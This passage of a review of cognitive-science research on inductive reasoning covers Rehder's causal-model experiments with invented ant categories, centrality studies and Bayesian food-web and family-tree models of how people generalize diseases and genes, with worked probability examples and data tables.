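However, the students behind these averages split evenly into two groups. Fifteen gave higher ratings to explained properties than to blank ones, and they ignored typicality for the explained properties. The other 15 rated both kinds about equally and used typicality for both. Rehder concluded that people choose between the explanation and typicality instead of combining them. But Rehder identified the groups by looking at the ratings, so the split needs testing with new participants. The split is also a problem for any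 claim that people always use a cause when they know one, because half of these students read an explanation on every trial for one of their categories and apparently didn't use it.

**Diversity.** In the second experiment, 24 New York University students saw two ants with the same new property. The ants either matched on all five features or shared only the one that could cause the property. Varied pairs received higher average ratings than matching pairs for blank properties (63.7 versus 54.6), but variety made no difference for explained properties.

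The average rating for explained properties was 75.0, which is what the equation predicts if the mechanism always works, since 75% of the ants have the cause. The diversity result is weaker than it looks, because 11 of the 24 students ignored variety even for blank properties. Another 11 used variety for blank properties but not for explained ones. The remaining two followed neither pattern.

**Similarity.** In the third experiment, another 24 students judged how likely a second ant was to have the first ant's new property. Suppose the first ant has features 1, 2 and 3 but not 4. An ant with only features 1 and 2 matches it on three of the four, while an ant with only features 1 and 4 matches it on one. Both of these ants have feature 1, so they should be equally likely to have a property that feature 1 causes.

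The more similar ant received ratings 34 points higher for blank properties but only 6 points higher for explained properties, for which it mattered much more whether the second ant had the cause. All but one of the students showed this pattern. Mary Lassaline found in 1996 that sharing a cause strengthens such inferences, and Rehder added that they become much weaker when people know the cause is absent.

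The remaining 6 points were statistically significant, and the equation doesn't predict them. Some students may have suspected that the explanation was incomplete. If an unlisted feature also helps to produce stinging venom, an ant that matches the first one in other ways is a little more likely to share that feature. Or they may have let similarity influence them even though they had a better guide. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

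The results were clearer in the third experiment than in the first, where they were split. One likely reason is that the third experiment varied whether the target had the cause. Every ant in the first experiment had it, so students who wanted their answers to differ between trials could base those differences only on the other features.

### How common and how reliable is the cause?

These results don't yet show that people reason with a causal model. The explanation might just draw attention to one feature, so that people compare the ants on that feature and ignore the rest. They would then give high ratings whenever the second ant had iron sulfate in its blood, without considering how causes produce effects.

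Rehder ran two preliminary studies that help distinguish these accounts. In one study, two of the category's four features occurred in 90% of its members and the other two in 60%. Students gave an average rating of 89.9 when the more common features caused the new property and 54.0 when the less common ones did.

The other study kept all the features at 75% but changed how reliable the mechanism was. Some students were told that high iron sulfate always results in a stinging bite, and others that it often does, but not always. The average ratings were 86.0 for the reliable mechanisms and 68.1 for the less reliable ones. Attention to a single feature can't explain this difference, because the feature was the same and equally common in both cases.

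The ratings move in the directions the equation predicts, but their sizes fit less well. If the mechanism always works and there is no background cause, the equation gives 90 and 60 for the first study, close to the students' ratings of 89.9 and 54.0. For the second study, it gives at most 75, but the students' rating was 86.0. A background cause with a probability of 0.44 would account for the 86.0, but it would also raise the predicted rating for features that occurred in 60% of members to about 78, and students rated those only 54.0.

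The students may have assumed different background causes in the two studies, or moved the slider partly to show how confident they were. They could also have used a simpler rule, such as starting from the percentage for the cause and adjusting it when the mechanism sounded especially reliable or unreliable. This rule uses the right causal information and gives almost the same answers as the equation when there is a single cause, so more complicated causal structures are a better test of which one people use.

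### Does the cause need to be central?

If an animal's DNA causes a property, many people would expect that property to be widespread in the animal's species. One possible reason is that every member of the species has the DNA. Another is that DNA is central, meaning that many of the animal's other features depend on it. Sloman, Love and Ahn (1997) argue in *Feature Centrality and Conceptual Coherence* that it is hard to imagine something without its central features. For instance, a robin that doesn't eat is harder to imagine than one that doesn't chirp.

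Rehder's fourth experiment made one feature central while keeping it as common as the others. Twenty-four students learned that iron sulfate causes the ants' other three features. For example, it provides extra iron, which the ant uses to make extra red blood cells that thicken its blood. Each of the four features still occurred in 75% of the ants. In a second category, the features had no causal links.

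The students didn't generalize a new property more strongly when the central feature caused it. This agrees with the equation, which doesn't include a cause's other effects. It also follows from the Markov condition, since if you know how common iron sulfate is, you learn nothing more about the venom from the fact that iron sulfate also thickens the blood. However, a null result from 24 people can't rule out a small effect of centrality.

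The fifth experiment let centrality change how common the features were. All the ants had feature 1, which caused feature 2, which caused feature 3, which caused feature 4. Students learned no percentages for the last three features, so they had to infer them from the chain. If every link has a causal power of 0.8 and there are no background causes, the equation gives these values:

| Feature that causes the new property | Share of ants with the feature | Share of ants with the new property |
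|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Feature 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Feature 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Feature 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The ratings of 24 students followed this order, although the difference between features 1 and 2 was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When feature 1 caused the new property, the average rating was 91.5, the highest in any of the five experiments. When students learned about the same features without the chain, they still rated feature 1 highest, but their ratings for the other three did not differ significantly.

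On its own, this experiment would also support centrality, because more features depend on those near the start of the chain. But centrality had no effect in the fourth experiment, where all the features were equally common. The simplest explanation for both results is that people generalize from central causes because those causes tend to be common. The chain result is also harder to explain with a rule that adjusts a stated percentage, since the students weren't given percentages for features 2 to 4. They had to reason that each step could fail, or at least that features further from the start were less certain.

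### When the new property has effects of its own

Constantinos Hadjichristidis and colleagues found evidence that seems to contradict Rehder's. In Hadjichristidis, Stevenson and Sloman (1999), in *Centrality and Property Induction*, 24 people read about two enzymes in squirrels: amylase, which many of the animal's bodily functions need, and streptokinase, which few of them need. They then estimated how likely mice were to have each enzyme. Other questions used less similar animals. The average ratings were:

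| Animals compared | Many functions depend on the property | Few functions depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar, such as squirrels and mice | 75 | 55 |
| Less similar but in the same broad group, such as bears and mice | 53 | 47 |
| From different groups, such as eagles and mice | 44 | 47 |

Only the difference for similar animals was clearly significant. People might have lowered their ratings for streptokinase because the word "few" made it sound unimportant. Hadjichristidis (2000), in *Conceptual centrality and property induction*, checked this by adding a third property, about which the 34 students were given no information. For similar animals, the average ratings were 80 for the central property, 62 for the less central one and 58 for the third. The difference therefore came from higher ratings for the central property, not from lower ratings for the less central one.

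In *Feature centrality and property induction*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and colleagues (2004) reported four studies that support the same hypothesis for both artifacts and natural kinds. They propose that people project a feature to the extent that they believe it is central in both categories. On this view, people try to make the two categories' structures as alike as possible.

The disagreement with Rehder's fourth experiment is smaller than it appears, because the studies made different properties central. Rehder varied how many effects the cause of the new property had, while Hadjichristidis and colleagues varied how many effects the new property itself had. A causal model treats these cases differently. If the cause is already known to be present in 75% of ants, its other effects are irrelevant to how common the new property is. But if nobody knows whether mice have amylase, the functions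 that depend on amylase are evidence that they do.

Suppose a person initially gives mice a 0.5 chance of having an enzyme. The enzyme can produce each of several functions with a causal power of 0.8, and other causes can produce each function with probability 0.5. A mouse therefore has a given function with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if it has the enzyme and 0.5 if it doesn't. Learning that mice have one of the functions multiplies the odds that they have the enzyme by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. One function raises the probability of the enzyme to 0.64, and four raise it to 0.91.

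This also explains why similarity mattered. The participants didn't know which functions depended on amylase, so they couldn't check whether mice had them. But mice probably share most of a squirrel's functions and fewer of an eagle's. In Rehder's interpretation, people used similarity to estimate whether the effects were present, then reasoned back from those effects to the property.

The two accounts make different predictions for an animal that clearly lacks the functions. In the example above, each missing function multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so the enzyme with more effects should be less likely in that animal. If people only look for shared structure, a property that isn't central in the second animal should lose its advantage, but it needn't become less likely than other properties. The results so far suggest a small disadvantage but don't establish it. Hadjichristidis had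 24 students choose which of two properties a second mammal had. They chose the central one 95% of the time for similar mammals and 44% of the time for dissimilar ones. The 44% was significantly below chance in the analysis by item, but not in the analysis by participant. Telling people that the second animal lacks the functions would be a clearer test.

### Causes against effects, and centrality against frequency

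Hadjichristidis also tested whether people generalize causes more readily than their effects. In one question, squirrels had exceptional hearing that caused frequent headaches, and participants chose which of these properties mice were more likely to have. In two experiments with 24 students each, participants chose the cause in 70% and 77% of questions about similar mammals. When the questions listed the same properties without a causal link, they chose it in 56% and 63%.

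Centrality predicts this preference because the headaches depend on the hearing. Rehder's equation can also predict it if sharp hearing only sometimes causes headaches and few other things cause them, since more animals should then have the hearing than the headaches. The two predictions would differ for an effect with many other causes, because such an effect could easily be more common than any one of its causes.

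Other experiments in the thesis tested centrality against frequency. In one, 52 students read about 24 individual hippos. Some hippos had "neurine", a substance that controls neurons in the brain, and some had "folline", which controls hair follicles in the tail. Folline appeared in 16 of the hippos, and neurine in 12, 14 or 16, depending on the group. The students then judged how likely various animals were to have each substance.

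Neurine received an average rating of 80 for rhinos, compared with 66 for folline, and how often neurine had appeared among the hippos made no significant difference. This doesn't necessarily count against a theory based on how common properties are, because the students gave almost the same estimates of how many hippos had each substance. Many of them probably hadn't noticed that neurine was rarer, so they couldn't have used that difference in their ratings.

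When the students generalized from the 24 hippos to all hippos, neurine's advantage shrank to 2 points. Hadjichristidis suggests that frequency matters more within a species, because its members share many features that aren't central. A causal model could also explain the smaller advantage, since the students could judge the frequency in hippos directly from the sample, but for rhinos they had to rely on their beliefs about the substance's effects. The hippo question is also the closest to Rehder's task, in which students generalized from one ant to all ants.

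### Blank properties in categories with causal links

Causal knowledge can also influence generalization when people don't know what causes the new property. Rehder and Reid Hastie (2004) showed people a category member that had all the category's characteristic features and a blank property. People generalized the blank property more strongly if they had learned that the features cause one another.

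The explanation comes from an earlier theory about how people decide what belongs to a category. According to Rehder (1999), in *A Causal-Model Theory of Categorization*, something is a good member to the extent that the category's causal model would be likely to produce it. Suppose that 75% of ants have iron sulfate in their blood, and that it causes each of three other features with a power of 0.8. Background causes produce each of these features with probability 0.1. Then 64% of ants have each of the three features, and the probability of an ant with all four is

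$$0.75 \times 0.82^3 \approx 0.41$$

If the features were equally common but unrelated, the probability of an ant having all four would be only 0.75 × 0.64³, or about 0.20. The causal links also make an ant that has iron sulfate but none of its effects eight times less likely. An ant with all four features is therefore a better example of its species when the features are causally linked, and people may expect its other properties to be typical of the species too.

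People's judgments of category membership fit this theory fairly well. People gave higher ratings to ants that had both a cause and its effect, or neither, than to ants that had only one of the two. In one experiment, students learned the causal links but saw no training examples. The causal model's typical error was about 4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 to 10 points for a model that had the same number of free parameters but was based on similarity to an ideal member.

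Typicality effects may therefore be partly causal themselves, as Rehder suggests. People who see a blank property in a typical ant may assume that the ordinary workings of the species produced it, but if the ant has thin blood and a weak immune system, they may attribute the property to whatever went wrong. If so, the students who ignored explanations in the first experiment may still have been reasoning causally, but about unknown mechanisms. The typicality effect alone can't show this, because the similarity models predict the same ratings.

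The fourth experiment shows a limit to the influence of the category's structure. Students again saw an ant with all four features, and for one category they knew that the features were linked. The links didn't strengthen their generalizations because the students also knew what caused the new property.

The two sets of studies are harder to reconcile quantitatively. When Rehder fitted the 1999 model to the category judgments, the estimated causal powers of the links were between 0.22 and 0.40. In the generalization studies, several ratings were close to what the equation gives with a causal power of 1. The links weren't identical, and people may turn probabilities into ratings differently in the two tasks. Still, if people store a causal power for each link and use it for every judgment, the estimates should be closer together.

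### Invented ants and ready-made explanations

Inventing the categories let Rehder control what the students knew, but it also meant describing each animal as a short list of features. Such lists make matches easy to count, which should favor similarity. Students showed the usual effects of typicality, diversity and similarity for blank properties, so the invented categories don't seem to have stopped them reasoning as they would about real ones. That makes the small effect of similarity on explained properties more convincing.

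The explanations are a more serious limitation. On every trial with an explained property, the screen stated the cause just below the property. The students didn't have to remember an explanation, think of one, or decide which of several was relevant. Showing the cause every time also suggests that the experimenter wants people to use it. Half of the first group ignored the explanations anyway, but this pressure could have inflated the effect among the others. Rehder points out that using invented explanations could also have weakened the effect, because people may find an invented explanation about iron sulfate less plausible than one from their own knowledge.

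The tree experts and the students in the relevance experiments came up with causal explanations without prompting. But they weren't told how common or reliable a cause was, so those studies can't test the equation. The evidence that people use causes in the right proportions comes from other experiments.

Rehder's students also nearly always knew whether an animal had the relevant cause, or how common the cause was in the species. Someone who learns that an enzyme in rabbits' blood gives them a certain property often won't know whether foxes have the enzyme. Then similarity may be the best available evidence about the cause, as it seemed to be for the unknown functions of amylase. Kemp, Shafto and Tenenbaum combine inference from causes with inference from similarity in *An integrated account of generalization across objects and features*.

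## How do people judge properties that spread, such as diseases?

In Rehder's experiments, the cause of a new property was always inside the animal that had it. Diseases are different because one species can catch them from another. A person judging how likely foxes are to carry a bacterium may need to think about the rabbits they eat and what those rabbits eat.

*Inductive reasoning about causally transmitted properties* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2008) presents a mathematical model of these judgments. The model combines a food web, which shows which species eat which, with the general principle that an animal can catch a disease from its food. People can know one without the other. For example, a visitor to a foreign country may understand how diseases spread but not know what the local animals eat, while a child may have watched one animal eat another without realizing that this could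 pass on a disease.

### Listing every possible outbreak

The model starts with every set of species that might have the disease. For carrots, rabbits and foxes, there are eight sets, from none of them to all three. Each set needs a prior probability, which is how likely it is before anyone knows which species have the disease.

These probabilities come from simulating outbreaks. Each species has a small chance of catching the disease from outside the food web (the background rate). If a food is infected, each arrow from it to an animal that eats it has a chance of passing the disease on (the transmission rate). A set's prior probability is the proportion of simulated outbreaks that end with exactly that set of species infected. The transmission rate is therefore a causal power, and the different ways of catching the disease combine by the noisy-or rule.

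A background rate of 0.1 and a transmission rate of 0.5 fitted people's judgments best. With these values, a species whose food is healthy has a 0.1 chance of having the disease. A species whose food is infected stays healthy only if it catches the disease neither from its food nor from another source. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its chance of having the disease is 0.55. Multiplying the chances for carrots, rabbits and foxes, in that order, gives the probability of each set of infected species.

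| Species with the disease | Calculation | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Foxes only | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Rabbits only | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.45 | 0.0405 |
| Rabbits and foxes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.55 | 0.0495 |
| Carrots only | 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.9 | 0.0405 |
| Carrots and foxes | 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.1 | 0.0045 |
| Carrots and rabbits | 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.45 | 0.02475 |
| All three | 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 | 0.03025 |

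The premise that carrots have the disease rules out the first four sets. The remaining four have a total probability of 0.1. The two that include rabbits add up to 0.055, so the probability that rabbits have the disease is 0.055/0.1 = 0.55. The two that include foxes add up to 0.03475, so the probability for foxes is about 0.35. In a thousand simulated outbreaks, about 100 would include carrots, and of those, about 55 would include rabbits and 35 would include foxes.

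The general formula is

$$p(y \mid D) = \frac{\sum_{h:\; y \in h,\; D \subset h} p(h)}{\sum_{h:\; D \subset h} p(h)}$$

where $D$ contains the species in the premises, $y$ is the species in the conclusion, and $p(h)$ is the prior probability of the set $h$. The bottom line adds up the sets that fit the premises, and the top line adds up those that also fit the conclusion.

The simulation defines the prior probabilities and isn't meant to describe what people do. Shafto and colleagues didn't need to run it, because their food webs had only seven species and they could calculate the probabilities of all 128 sets exactly. *Context-Sensitive Induction* (2005), in which Shafto, Kemp and colleagues present an earlier version of the model, explicitly makes no suggestion about the process people use. People might consider only one or two possible outbreaks, or let activation spread through a mental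 network. If their ratings match the model, that doesn't show that they imagined a disease spreading.

### Why the direction of the food chain matters

Reversing an argument changes its strength. The four sets that include rabbits have a total probability of 0.145, and those that also include carrots add up to 0.055. If rabbits have the disease, the probability that carrots have it is therefore 0.055/0.145, or about 0.38, compared with 0.55 for the argument from carrots to rabbits. This difference, called causal asymmetry, arises because infected carrots can give rabbits the disease, whereas infected rabbits may have caught it from another source.

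Bayes' rule shows when the asymmetry occurs. For a prey species $X$ and its predator $Y$,

$$\frac{\Pr(Y \mid X)}{\Pr(X \mid Y)} = \frac{\Pr(Y)}{\Pr(X)}$$

so the argument from prey to predator is stronger whenever the predator is more likely to have the disease in the first place. Rabbits start at 0.145 and carrots at 0.1, because both have the same background rate but rabbits can also catch the disease from carrots.

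In the earlier network with infected water, the reverse argument was slightly stronger because the rabbits started with a higher probability than the foxes. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that the same can happen in their model if the prey has a much higher background rate, or if the prey eats many species and the predator eats few. Causal reasoning therefore predicts causal asymmetry only for some food webs and rates.

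The model also predicts causal distance, which means that arguments become weaker as the number of steps up the food chain increases. Let $b$ be the background rate and $t$ the transmission rate. The probability that a species has the disease when its food does is $q = b + (1-b)t = 0.55$. When the premise is about carrots, the rabbits may or may not have caught the disease, so the probability for foxes is

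$$q \cdot q + (1-q)\,b = 0.55 \times 0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.1 \approx 0.35$$

This is lower than $q$ by $(1-q)(q-b)$, which is positive in a simple chain unless one of the rates is 0 or 1. For an animal that eats only foxes, the probability would fall to about 0.26. In a more complicated web, distance may not weaken an argument, since a distant predator might also catch the disease by a route that bypasses the species in between.

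### Why genes need a different model

For genes, which don't spread through food, Shafto and colleagues used a taxonomic model that two of them had developed earlier. It places the species at the tips of a family tree. A property is either present or absent at the root, and it has a small chance of switching along the branches, as a gene might through mutation.

Suppose a property is equally likely to start as present or absent, and has a 0.1 chance of changing from one to the other on each branch. If one branch leads from a common ancestor to wolves and another to foxes, the two species match unless the property changes on exactly one of those branches. The probability of a match is 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.82. If two branches separate each species from their common ancestor, the probability falls to 0.70. Closer relatives are therefore more likely to share a property, and the argument from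 wolves to foxes is exactly as strong as the reverse.

The two models use the same formula for generalization and differ only in their prior probabilities. Both also resemble models that scientists use. Epidemiologists study how diseases pass through networks of contacts, and evolutionary biologists study how genes change along family trees.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, 14 people considered familiar food chains, such as carrots, rabbits and foxes, or plankton, salmon and grizzly bears. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), they rated how likely one species was to share another's bacterium, and how likely it was to share another's enzyme for reproduction.

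| Relation between the species | Bacterium | Enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| One step up the food chain | 5.09 | 3.16 |
| One step down the food chain | 4.42 | 3.24 |
| Two steps up the food chain | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Two mammals | 4.37 | 5.43 |
| A mammal and a bird | 4.11 | 3.68 |
| A mammal and a plant | 4.21 | 1.79 |

As predicted, the direction of the food chain mattered for the bacterium but not for the enzyme, while biological relationship mattered far more for the enzyme. The enzyme ratings also fell with distance in the food chain, which the taxonomic model doesn't predict directly. They fell partly because species two steps apart tend to be more distantly related, but when Shafto and colleagues compared only equally related pairs, the ratings still fell slightly, from 2.11 to 1.58.

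In the earlier study of fishermen, novices relied on similarity even when judging diseases. These participants weren't experts either, but they used the food chain when they knew which animals ate which. The novices may therefore have understood how diseases spread and lacked only the facts about sea creatures.

The second experiment supplied such facts about animals that participants couldn't have known. Twenty people studied seven cards for each of two food webs. Each card identified an animal only by a letter, such as "Animal A", and listed what the animal ate and what ate it. Participants never saw a diagram, so they had to work out the indirect connections. After passing a test, they judged all 42 possible arguments from one animal in a web to another, and they could still consult the cards.

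This time 1 meant very likely and 7 meant very unlikely, so lower ratings mean stronger arguments. The average rating was 2.00 for one step up the food chain, 3.65 for two steps up, 4.65 for three steps up and 4.50 for one step down.

Shafto and colleagues then tried different background and transmission rates in steps of 0.1. The model fit best with a background rate of 0.1 and a transmission rate of 0.5, giving correlations of 0.74 and 0.92 with people's ratings for the two webs. Those rates are plausible for a disease that usually spreads through food but doesn't infect every animal that eats it. Changing the rates moderately made little difference to the fit.

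In the third experiment, the animals had names, so people could also use what they knew about biological relationships. One web contained kelp, fish, sharks, dolphins and humans on an island, and the other contained mammals such as wolves, bobcats and squirrels. The cards now listed relatives as well as predators and prey. They wrongly described wolverines as rodents, but an informal survey suggested that people group them that way. Half of the 42 participants made judgments about a disease and half about a gene.

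The correlations between the models and people's ratings were:

| People's judgments | Food-web model, island | Food-web model, mammals | Family-tree model, island | Family-tree model, mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Gene | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Each model predicted one kind of judgment well and the other poorly, a pattern that psychologists call a double dissociation. Both groups saw the same animals and the same information on the cards, so the difference in their judgments must come from the property. For the disease, people also rated arguments up the food chain as stronger than arguments down it (2.86 against 4.30). The corresponding difference for the gene, 3.43 against 3.68, was not significant.

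### Do the results require a causal model?

The disease results are impressive because Shafto and colleagues used the same two rates in the food-web model as in the second experiment, without adjusting the model to fit the new ratings. But a correlation measures only whether ratings rise and fall with the model's predictions. It doesn't show that people thought rabbits had a 55% chance of catching a disease from carrots, or that they combined the probabilities correctly.

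The gene results are weaker evidence for model-based inference. Shafto and colleagues built the family trees from other people's similarity ratings. They report that the similarity-coverage model fitted the gene judgments about as well as the taxonomic model did, so people could have been thinking about inheritance along a family tree or just judging how alike the animals were.

Similarity explains people's judgments about diseases poorly. Much of the food-web model's fit to these judgments comes from which species are close together in the web, though the direction of the arrows clearly helps too. *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared the food-web model with one that ignored direction and assumed only that neighbors in the web tend to share diseases. The simpler model's correlations with the disease ratings were 0.69 and 0.74, compared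 with 0.83 and 0.80 for a version of the food-web model with a transmission rate of 0.6.

A person could also start with a high rating, lower it for each step, and lower it further for going down the food chain. This rule would produce both causal asymmetry and causal distance without using probabilities. Kemp and Tenenbaum's comparison doesn't include such a rule.

The number of species a predator eats could help to distinguish the simple rule from the full model. If a predator has a disease and eats only one species, that species is a likely source, but each species is less likely to be the source if the predator eats several. In the full model with the fitted rates, the probability that a particular prey species has the disease falls from 0.38 when the predator eats nothing else to 0.30 when it eats one other species. The simple rule doesn't include the other prey, so its rating is the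 same in both cases.

Shafto and colleagues tested this prediction in their earlier paper and found no significant effect in either of two experiments. They suggest that people may find it harder to reason backward through a causal chain, or that rating one argument at a time isn't sensitive enough to detect the effect. The comparison also involved only a few arguments, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result means the model's predictions about distance and direction have more support than its prediction about competing sources.

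A list of features could also produce the same predictions as the model. Shafto and colleagues imagine a scientist who has recorded how a thousand diseases are distributed among the species on an island. The scientist could predict the distribution of a new disease by comparing it with the old ones, without knowing how any of them spread. But the old records would become unreliable if the food web changed, for example if people began to eat kelp and mako sharks stopped eating tuna, whereas someone who understood transmission could adjust immediately. The experiments didn't test such a change. But participants in the second experiment had no records of past diseases among the unnamed animals, so they must have applied some general knowledge about how diseases spread.

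### Other structures for other properties

Kemp and Tenenbaum treat the food-web model as one example of a broader theory. In this theory, a person's background knowledge consists of a structure, which represents how the categories are related, and a process, which describes how a property is likely to be distributed over that structure. Together they provide the prior probabilities, and the same formula applies to every kind of property. The table shows what four such models predict when cheetahs have a new property.

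| New property | Structure | Process | Species most likely to share it with cheetahs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a certain enzyme | Family tree | Close relatives tend to match | Lions |
| Ideally eats about 15 grams of sodium a week | Line of body weights | Animals of similar weight tend to match | Gazelles |
| Is heavy enough to set off most pit traps | Line of body weights | Heavier animals are more likely to have it | Giraffes |
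| Carries the disease leptospirosis | Food web | Predators catch it from prey | Hyenas |

The two properties that depend on weight show why the structure alone isn't enough. Both use the same line, but a gazelle is a better guess for sodium and a giraffe for the trap. Kemp and Tenenbaum compared the two processes on four sets of judgments about properties that require passing a threshold, like the weight needed to set off a trap. Correlations with people's judgments were between 0.88 and 0.96 for the model in which such a property becomes more likely toward one end of the line, and between 0.09 and 0.57 for the model in which neighbors tend to match. A threshold of strength could also explain the earlier result about dogs and barbed wire.

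Tenenbaum, Kemp and Shafto explain in *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive reasoning* that Heit had already proposed essentially the same Bayesian formula in 1998, but without a formal method for finding the prior probabilities. Heit suggested that people might remember familiar properties and count how many are distributed in each possible way. Kemp and Tenenbaum tested a model of this kind on arguments about whether all mammals share a blank property. Its correlation with people's rankings was 0.27, compared with 0.90 for the family-tree model, so the added structure improved the predictions considerably, at least for those arguments.

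In this account, people can make a model-based inference without thinking about causes. For example, they can use a family tree without thinking about genes or mutations. Kemp and Tenenbaum call all such structured knowledge a "theory", even when the person isn't aware of it.

### Who decides which structure applies?

These causal models don't explain how people know which structure to use for each property. Shafto and colleagues chose the food web for diseases and the family tree for genes, but they acknowledge that people have to work this out for themselves. Similarity theories have the same problem, as the bodyguard example showed.

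The researchers also choose how causes combine. The noisy-or rule suits a disease that an animal can catch from a single infected meal, but not a recessive trait such as blue eyes, which a child must inherit from both parents. The food-web model assumes all species are equally resistant to disease, although the tree experts in earlier studies considered resistance important.

With enough freedom to choose, a researcher could find a Bayesian model to fit almost any ratings. Kemp and Tenenbaum accept this and propose that a model should have few adjustable numbers and that its assumptions should agree with common knowledge about the subject. The food-web model meets both requirements. In *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive learning and reasoning*, Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Kemp (2006) say that the general approach, unlike a specific model, isn't meant to be falsifiable. They think researchers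 should judge it by whether it leads to specific models that explain a range of results. The food-web model can be wrong, as the missing effect of a predator's other prey shows. But researchers could keep the theory behind it and use a different model, so the successful correlations support the particular models much more than the theory.

One way to answer the objection is to explain how people infer the right structure from the argument itself. If people are told that gazelles have "property P", they may suspect a disease when the conclusion is about lions, but an inherited trait when it is about a close relative of gazelles. Kemp and Tenenbaum suggest that people expect an experimenter to include a reasonable number of strong arguments. Suppose that only 10 of 100 possible arguments are strong if P is a disease, and a different 10 are strong if P is inherited. If the experimenter picks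 strong arguments half the time, each strong one has a 5% chance of appearing and each weak one has about a 0.56% chance. An argument that is strong only for diseases is then nine times more likely to appear if P is a disease. This proposal resembles the relevance theory's assumption that premises are informative, but it also gives a probability for each interpretation. Kemp and Tenenbaum suggest it for future experiments and don't test it.

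Tenenbaum and colleagues propose that people can learn the structures themselves by the same Bayesian reasoning, applied at a higher level. A learner who sees which animals share which features can look for the tree that best explains the pattern, and can also compare trees with other kinds of structure, such as lines or separate clusters. People can learn other structures from what they are told. For example, many people have heard that lions eat gazelles but have never seen it happen. If people learn structures in these ways, they need to know less from the start, though they still need a set of possible structures to compare.

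*The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2016) describes a program that learns a network of connections between items. The program can connect items in any pattern but is biased toward using few connections. Given the features of 50 mammals, it learned a network that predicted people's inductive judgments about as well as a tree did. Given people's estimates of the distances between American cities, its network predicted judgments about those cities much better than a tree, though somewhat worse than a flat map. For these judgments, researchers may not need to choose a special structure for each subject. But the connections have no direction, so the method can't account for causal asymmetry: it treats an argument and its reverse as equally strong. Lake and colleagues didn't test it on diseases.

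More recently, *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people build a small model when they need one, using whatever knowledge seems relevant, rather than storing a complete structure for every kind of question. In the paper's computer version, a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text) reads a description of a situation and proposes relevant variables and the dependencies between them. It then writes a short program that expresses these dependencies as probabilities, and a separate Bayesian calculation uses the program to answer the question.

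Wong and colleagues compared this system with people's judgments about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the last of three experiments, the stories contained details that other participants had invented, so the researchers couldn't specify all the variables in advance. The system matched people's judgments better than the language model's direct answers did.

This partly answers the objection, because the researchers no longer built a separate model for each story. But they gave the language model examples of turning other stories into programs, and it had learned what tends to be relevant from far more text than any person reads. The results therefore show that a system can choose its own variables and still reason much as people do, but not that people choose theirs the same way.

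## How do people combine causal knowledge with similarity?

Suppose a duck has gene X, and gene X causes an animal's body to make enzyme Y. To infer that a goose also has the enzyme, a person needs to think about both causes and similarity. Someone who thinks only about causes can infer that the duck has the enzyme, but has no reason to expect the gene in the goose. If they consider only similarity, they can infer that the goose has the gene, but they don't connect the gene with the enzyme.

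The example comes from *Combining causal and similarity-based reasoning* (Kemp, Shafto and colleagues, 2006). Rehder's first experiment had suggested that each person relies on either causes or similarity, not both. Kemp and colleagues suspected that people usually combine them, because they rarely know everything that affects a property.

They illustrate this with three smokers. Tim and Tom are identical twins, Zach is unrelated to them, and Tim has lung cancer. Someone who reasoned only from the fact that smoking causes lung cancer with probability 0.3 would judge Tom and Zach equally likely to have it. But most people would worry more about Tom, because something in Tim's genes or surroundings probably made smoking more dangerous for him, and Tom probably shares it. Tom's similarity to Tim is therefore evidence about causes that nobody has observed.

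### Filling in a table of animals and properties

Kemp and colleagues treat such questions as filling in the blanks in a table. Each row is an animal and each column is a property:

| | Gene X | Enzyme Y |
|---|---|---|
| Duck | Yes | ? |
| Goose | ? | ? |

Most causal theories predict one property of an animal from another property of the same animal, and assume that different animals are independent. Similarity theories predict whether one animal has a property from whether another animal has it, and assume that different properties are independent. Neither kind of theory can use a duck's gene to predict a goose's enzyme, because both the animal and the property are different. Kemp and Jern (2013), in *A taxonomy of inductive problems*, use this kind of inference as an example of a problem that researchers had neglected.

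The 2006 model removes the independence between animals by turning the probabilities in the causal network into hidden facts about each animal. If the gene has a causal power of 0.75, the model assumes that the link from gene to enzyme works in 75% of animals and fails in the rest, perhaps because they lack a second substance that the link needs. The model also assumes that similar animals tend to share these hidden facts, and uses a family tree like the one for genes in the previous section to determine how often they do.

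Suppose half of all birds have gene X, the link works in 75% of birds, and 20% of birds have some other source of the enzyme. A bird with the gene then has the enzyme with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8, and a bird without the gene has it with probability 0.2. To represent similarity, suppose each hidden fact about the goose has a 0.6 chance of being copied from the duck. Otherwise, it takes a new value at the usual rate for birds.

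If the duck has the gene, the goose has it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The probability that the goose has the enzyme is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5 before anyone tested the duck.

Now suppose tests show that both birds have the gene but the duck lacks the enzyme. The link must have failed in the duck, and the duck must have no other source of the enzyme. The probability that the link works in the goose is therefore only 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and the probability that the goose has another source is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The goose's chance of having the enzyme falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.92, or about 0.36. It would still be 0.8 for a bird so distantly related to the duck that its link and other sources were independent of the duck's. The reasoning is the same as in the case of the twins.

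### Three ways to combine two kinds of knowledge

In their 2012 paper, Kemp and colleagues compared this model with two alternatives that use the same causal network and the same tree.

- **Averaging the answers** (output combination). One mental system uses only the causal network and another uses only the tree. Each gives its own answer, and the person takes a weighted average.
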